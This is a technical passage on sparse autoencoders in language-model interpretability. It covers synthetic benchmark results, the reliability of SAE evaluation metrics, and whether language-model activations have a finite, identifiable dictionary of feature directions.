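The main benchmark results combine the effects of imperfect training and too few latents, since an SAE with 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 atoms separately. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* used SAEs with 16,384 latents in its test of repairs for dead latents, so each atom could have its own latent. The table shows F1 for all atoms and for the rarest quarter, and the last column gives the results with those repairs.

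| SAE | All atoms | Rarest quarter | Rarest quarter, modified recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | Not tested |
| Matching pursuit | 0.78 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Natural-gradient method | 0.97 | 0.95 | Not tested |

An SAE can have enough latents and still miss most of the rare atoms, as the JumpReLU SAE did with its original recipe. It did far better with a different recipe, so the first result is weak evidence about what the architecture can do. Each result with a modified recipe comes from a single run, but the improvements are much larger than the differences between runs of the original recipes.

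Matching pursuit was the best of the five standard types here, with an average cosine of 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for the others before modification. It also detected rare atoms slightly better than average ones. Its poor recovery in the narrower SAEs may therefore be largely due to the missing latents. When an atom has no latent of its own, matching pursuit can reconstruct it from several unrelated ones.

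The natural-gradient method came close to perfect detection even though the data violate most of the classical conditions. This is the clearest demonstration that recovery doesn't require those conditions. But the method assumes that a feature is either on or off, and the benchmark's coefficients are nearly constant, so the data suit it unusually well.

### Checking the metrics used on language models

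Researchers can also use the known atoms to test the metrics they use when the atoms are unknown. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark and compared three metrics with the true average cosine. He also included SAEs with deliberately damaged weights and an "oracle" built from 4,096 true atoms and their exact coefficients.

The three metrics are:

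- Sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict a label.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which switches off the latents most relevant to one feature and checks whether a classifier for that feature suffers more than classifiers for related features.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which trains a classifier on two features that always occur together, then checks whether switching off the latents for the unwanted feature removes the bias.

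A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a metric ranks the SAEs exactly as the true cosines do.

| Metric | Rank correlation with few latents | With many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single atoms | 0.70 (1 latent) | 0.49 (16 latents) |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare atoms | 0.55 (1 latent) | 0.82 (16 latents) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | 0.60 (500 latents) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10 latents) | −0.64 (500 latents) |

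SCR is hard to defend after this test. Even with 10 latents, where its correlation looks good, it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP showed no relationship with the true cosines at its usual setting of 10 latents. It also tracked recovery better on atoms too rare to expect the SAEs to learn them, which suggests that it measures something other than recovery.

Sparse probing did best, but it doesn't distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones very well. With 16 latents, accuracy on single common atoms was above 99% for almost every SAE, while their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Part of the correlation may come from L0, which varied within each type of SAE and could affect both scores.

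On Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues found that BatchTopK SAEs with fixed random decoder directions predicted labels from a single latent as accurately as fully trained ones (0.70 for both at an L0 of 225). The random-decoder SAEs still had trained encoders, so their latents could learn to respond to useful features even though their atoms pointed in random directions. High single-latent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are right.

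Another of their baselines trained the decoder but kept each atom's cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. It scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. In this test, a language model describes a latent and another predicts from the description when the latent activates. The restriction still allows an atom to have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a true atom perpendicular to its starting direction. Chanin could not check automated interpretability against known atoms, because the test requires features that have a meaning in natural language.

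### From the benchmark to language models

*SynthSAEBench* describes itself as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This would follow if language-model activations were at least as difficult in every other respect. They are probably more difficult in some ways, since they contain rarer features, massive activations and dependence between tokens. But they may be easier in others, since few of their common features may belong to strict trees, and a language model could learn to keep features that often occur together further apart than random directions.

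A failure is still evidence against that SAE and training recipe, especially if it persists when the synthetic settings change. The benchmark also reproduces several results from language models, including the good probing scores and poor reconstructions of Matryoshka SAEs. This makes its comparisons of SAEs more credible, but it doesn't establish that a language model's features resemble the synthetic ones.

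Success on synthetic data is much less informative than failure, because the experimenter chose the features. As *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges, nobody knows the right number of atoms for a language model, how strongly they correlate or how deep their trees are. The natural-gradient method, for example, had a much larger lead on the synthetic data than on Gemma-2-2B.

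## Whether a finite true dictionary exists

Every recovery theorem assumes that a fixed, finite list of atoms produced the data. Under this assumption, each activation is a sum of a few atoms, each atom is a single direction, and the rest is unstructured noise. If language models don't represent things this way, SAEs have no true atoms to recover.

### An optimal dictionary that never stops growing

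Wider SAEs keep learning narrower latents. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate latents for its letters, digits and base64-encoded ordinary text. Dorrell shows that an L1 penalty alone can cause endless splitting, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the list of atoms is endless.

If two atoms are active on an activation, a single new atom that points at the activation reconstructs it equally well with a smaller L1 norm. With unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary can therefore give every ray of data (a half-line starting at the decoder bias) its own atom.

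Suppose the true dictionary has ten perpendicular, unit-length atoms, and every activation is the sum of two of them with coefficients of 1. With a decoder bias of zero, the true dictionary's coefficients have an L1 norm of 2 on every activation. A dictionary with one atom for each of the 45 possible pairs has an L1 norm of only √2 (about 1.41), so an L1 penalty favors it over the correct ten atoms. If the coefficients vary, the sums of each pair fill part of a plane, which contains infinitely many rays. The optimal dictionary therefore keeps splitting into more atoms as the amount of data grows, even though the true dictionary has only ten.

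Splitting can stop early if many activations lie on the same ray. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points that form a cross in two dimensions, and only four latents stayed active. The L1 penalty also leaves small errors uncorrected. Dorrell's loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the L1 norm. If an error of length r remains, a new atom in its direction with a small coefficient z lowers the squared error by about 2rz and raises the penalty by 2λz, so it lowers the loss only if r is greater than λ.

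Training a TopK SAE with a high enough L0 doesn't reward feature splitting, just as it doesn't reward absorption. If features kept splitting in very wide SAEs of this kind, that would be better evidence against a finite dictionary.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) make a related case in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A canonical set of units would be complete, and none of its members would break down further. Earlier work by the same group, as summarized in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), found that some new latents in larger SAEs represent features that smaller SAEs lack entirely, while others are narrower versions of existing latents. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, which broke down a latent for Einstein, for example, into directions for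 scientists, Germany and famous people.

This is good evidence that SAE latents are often not atoms, but it doesn't rule out atoms. Peng and colleagues expect small SAEs to learn mixtures of atoms, which they call molecules. In their SAE with 4,096 latents for gemini-embedding-2, one latent activates on both mathematical transforms and the Transformers films. The SAE with 131,072 latents represents these separately. The median cosine between latents for two-letter beginnings such as "ap" and "ad" also falls from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, though the larger SAE also had twice as many active latents. Peng and colleagues treat the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so the comparison can't show whether those latents would split in a still larger SAE.

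### Features that fill more than one dimension

The premise also requires each feature to have a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports apparent exceptions in Mistral and Llama models, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace.

An SAE could represent the circle of points (cos φ, sin φ) with N evenly spaced atoms. The table gives the average squared error when only the nearest atom is active, and the average L1 norm when the two nearest atoms together reconstruct each point exactly.

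| Atoms | Cosine between neighbors | Squared error, one active | L1 norm, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.0057 | 1.006 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.0003 | 1.0003 |

Adding atoms always helps, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Rotating all the atoms by the same angle leaves every number in the table unchanged, so the data determine the plane of the circle but not the atoms.

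Peng and colleagues argue that curved features are compatible with ordinary atoms, because correlated coefficients can create a curve. For example, three perpendicular atoms with the coefficients

1 + cos φ, 1 + cos(φ − 120°), 1 + cos(φ − 240°)

trace a perfect circle around the point (1, 1, 1) without any negative coefficients. This keeps the dictionary finite but doesn't make it identifiable. Turning the three atoms together around the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1) gives a different dictionary that traces the same circle.

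Real SAEs may not cover curved features as densely as the table suggests. In the toy SAEs of Michaud and colleagues, extra latents soon stopped helping when a feature's strength, or radius, varied, probably because of the encoder. A ReLU latent activates on one side of a flat boundary, which cuts a narrow arc off a circle of fixed radius. If the radius varies, a latent with the same boundary activates on long vectors from a wide range of directions but not on short ones, so it can't select a narrow range of directions.

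In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analyze the regions where different types of latents activate. These regions have flat boundaries for ReLU and JumpReLU latents, while TopK latents can separate concepts by angle. TopK SAEs might therefore still cover a curved feature when its strength varies, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Hindupur and colleagues also report that standard SAEs missed concepts that flat boundaries can't separate, or that differ in dimension, while an SAE designed for such concepts found them.

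Dense covering matters most if it uses up latents that could otherwise represent rare features. In the model by Michaud and colleagues, the loss on each feature falls as N^−β with the number of latents N assigned to it, and feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1 + α. If β is smaller than α, a shrinking share of new latents goes to new features. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05. If all features were like that and 1 + α were 1.2, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about 7.5 times as many features.

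Evidence from language models suggests that dense covering is uncommon. Michaud and colleagues looked for decoder directions with very close neighbors in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine above 0.97, the value for neighboring atoms when 24 are evenly spaced around a circle. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, they found that all of these close neighbors were dead. This search would have missed a coarser covering with four or eight latents.

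### Structure in what SAEs leave out

The theorems treat whatever the atoms don't explain as independent noise. Engels and colleagues tried to predict each SAE's error, the part of the activation it leaves unexplained, from the activation itself. They used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitting a linear map on 150,000 and testing it on the rest.

The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. A separate linear function explained 70% to 95% of the variance of the error's squared length in most cases, though less in the first and last few layers. Larger SAEs also tended to make large errors on tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly.

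The first result doesn't by itself contradict the theorems, because they require the noise to be independent of the sum of atoms Ax, not of the activation y, which includes the noise. If an SAE recovered Ax perfectly, its error would be the noise itself. In any direction where Ax doesn't vary, the activation would be the noise plus a constant, so a linear map could predict the error in that direction perfectly.

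The error's length is predictable, which is stronger evidence of structure. The length of Gaussian noise with equal variance in all 2,304 dimensions would vary by only about 1.5% between tokens, and no linear function of the activation could predict this variation. Missing features would explain the result better. If they are nearly perpendicular and have fixed coefficients, each adds a fixed amount to the squared error when it is active, and a linear function can add up these amounts. Massive activations might also inflate the figures, because the function could score well just by separating a few extreme tokens from the rest.

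Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that their map can't predict the nonlinear error. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider, as long as L0 was about the same. At other layers it decreased somewhat. Three further tests compared the two parts of the error or tried to reduce the nonlinear part:

- SAEs trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and their latents were slightly less interpretable.
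- A better method of choosing coefficients, with the decoder unchanged, lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.
- Adding either part back to the SAE's output improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The last test makes it unlikely that the nonlinear part is irrelevant noise. Engels and colleagues suspect that it contains few missing linear features and that wider SAEs may never learn it. The difference between 59% and 54% only weakly supports this, since both SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained. The test with better coefficients rules out only some encoder faults, and the learned atoms could still be wrong.

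Structured error would bias the estimated atoms in the same way as a missing correlated feature. If the unexplained part averages 0.2 in a direction perpendicular to a feature's atom whenever that feature is active, the estimate tilts by 11 degrees, and more data does not reduce the tilt.

### When a finite dictionary is unique

Peng and colleagues approach the premise from the other side. They postulate that a finite dictionary reproduces every activation exactly, with nonnegative coefficients and at most k active atoms, and ask how much freedom remains. They require

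‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every v with at most 2k nonzero coefficients. This prevents atoms from nearly canceling in groups of up to 2k.

They also need a richness condition. Every set of k atoms must be the support of some possible input, and the coefficients that occur for each set must not all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary that meets the same requirement on cancellation can reproduce all the activations with fewer than k active atoms. Any alternative with the same number of atoms and the same k has the same atoms, though possibly in a different order, and one with fewer atoms must sometimes use at least 2k of them at once. The proof links each true atom to the alternative's atoms that reconstruct it. It then shows that if the alternative always uses fewer than 2k atoms at once, each true atom can be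 matched to a different one of these linked atoms, so the alternative can't be smaller.

The ten-atom example shows why the coefficients have to vary. When they are all 1, a dictionary with one atom for each of the 45 pairs reproduces every data point using a single active atom. The theorem doesn't apply here because the coefficients for each pair always lie on a single line. If the coefficients vary freely, the data lie on infinitely many rays, and no finite list of atoms can include one for each ray.

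The condition on supports is very strong. With 131,072 atoms and k = 128, there are about 10^439 possible supports, and each must occur for some possible input, though not necessarily in the training data. A support that contains "labrador" without "dog" can't occur for any input, so one strict parent-child pair is enough to violate the condition. The three atoms that trace a circle also violate it if they are always active together.

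### Directions that persist

If common atoms exist, SAEs of different widths should find the same ones, and so should SAEs trained on different texts. Peng and colleagues tested both predictions on their two embedding models, counting two decoder directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for gemini-embedding-2 and 69.4% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a match in every larger SAE. Comparing activations on the same texts instead of directions, and requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

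To compare training data, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the main collection and four other selections of text. Two of these selections separated the datasets built from Wikipedia from the rest, and the other two were chosen at random. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across the SAEs. At most 15% of principal components, the directions of greatest variance, matched, with a median of 1%.

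Chance can't explain these matches, since random directions in so many dimensions almost never have a cosine near 0.7. However, the principal components are a weak baseline, because small changes in the data can rotate them freely when several have almost the same variance.

Latents can persist across SAE sizes even when there are no true atoms. If a small SAE covers a circle with 24 latents and a larger one uses 100 evenly spaced latents, each of the 24 is within 1.8 degrees of one of the 100. All 24 would count as persistent even though the circle has no preferred directions.

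Peng and colleagues also used a stricter method, which counts a match only if neither direction has any other partner above the threshold. Directions on a densely covered circle would not count as matches because each would have many partners. Across different training data, the strict method still matched 25% to 57% of directions, so dense covering is unlikely to explain most of the matches.

A coarse covering could pass even the strict test. Two sets of four atoms spaced 90 degrees apart around the same circle are never offset by more than 45 degrees, so the cosine between nearest atoms is at least 0.707, just above the threshold. Almost every rotation also gives each atom only one partner. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would exclude most of these accidental matches.

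### Random networks and random directions

True atoms, if they exist, might also come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). For one kind of copy, they redrew every weight, including the token embeddings, from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the corresponding trained weights.

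They ran an automated interpretability test on 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, especially in the larger models. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

A random network still gives the same token the same embedding each time. Before the first layer, its activations are therefore trivially sparse sums, with one atom per token and one active atom at a time. The finite dictionary that exists here is just a list of tokens. Later layers may preserve much of this structure. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers make activations sparser, but they do not settle the mechanism.

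However, the trained models' latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while the random models' latents mostly stayed specific to one or a few tokens. This suggests that training adds more abstract features, which average interpretability scores don't detect.

Korznikov and colleagues reverse this setup, using a trained language model and an SAE whose decoder directions stay at or near random values. On Gemma-2-2B, fully trained JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160 explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for fixed random directions and 79% for directions kept near a random start. They also tested whether changing latents could alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for fixed random directions and up to 0.78 for directions kept near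 a random start.

They present these results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. The results also make the persistence tests more valuable, because two SAEs with different fixed random directions could score well on some standard metrics even though hardly any of their directions would match.

Common tokens could still produce persistent latents, since they appear in almost any collection of text. An SAE trained on a transformer with random weights might therefore pass both of Peng and colleagues' tests. Both of their embedding models were trained, so the published percentages don't show how much of the persistence comes from training.

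### An experiment that could separate the two views

A better test would train TopK SAEs of several widths on separate halves of a large text collection, using activations from a language model that predicts the next token. L0 would have to be high enough that a shortage of active latents didn't force features to merge. The same procedure would then run on three controls:

- Activations from the same architecture with all weights randomized, including the embeddings.
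- Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.
- Synthetic activations built from circles and other curved features, with no preferred directions.

The main result would be the number of strict matches at cosine thresholds of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, counted separately for latents that respond to one token and those that respond to many.

If the trained model has a finite dictionary of learned features, its SAEs should share many more latents of the second kind than any control. The number of shared latents should rise with width, and most matches should remain at a threshold of 0.95. If most disappear at 0.95, as they would for coarsely covered circles, the SAEs probably share subspaces instead of individual atoms. If a randomized network has just as many matches, that would suggest that persistence comes from the text and the architecture, even if a finite dictionary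 describes both networks.
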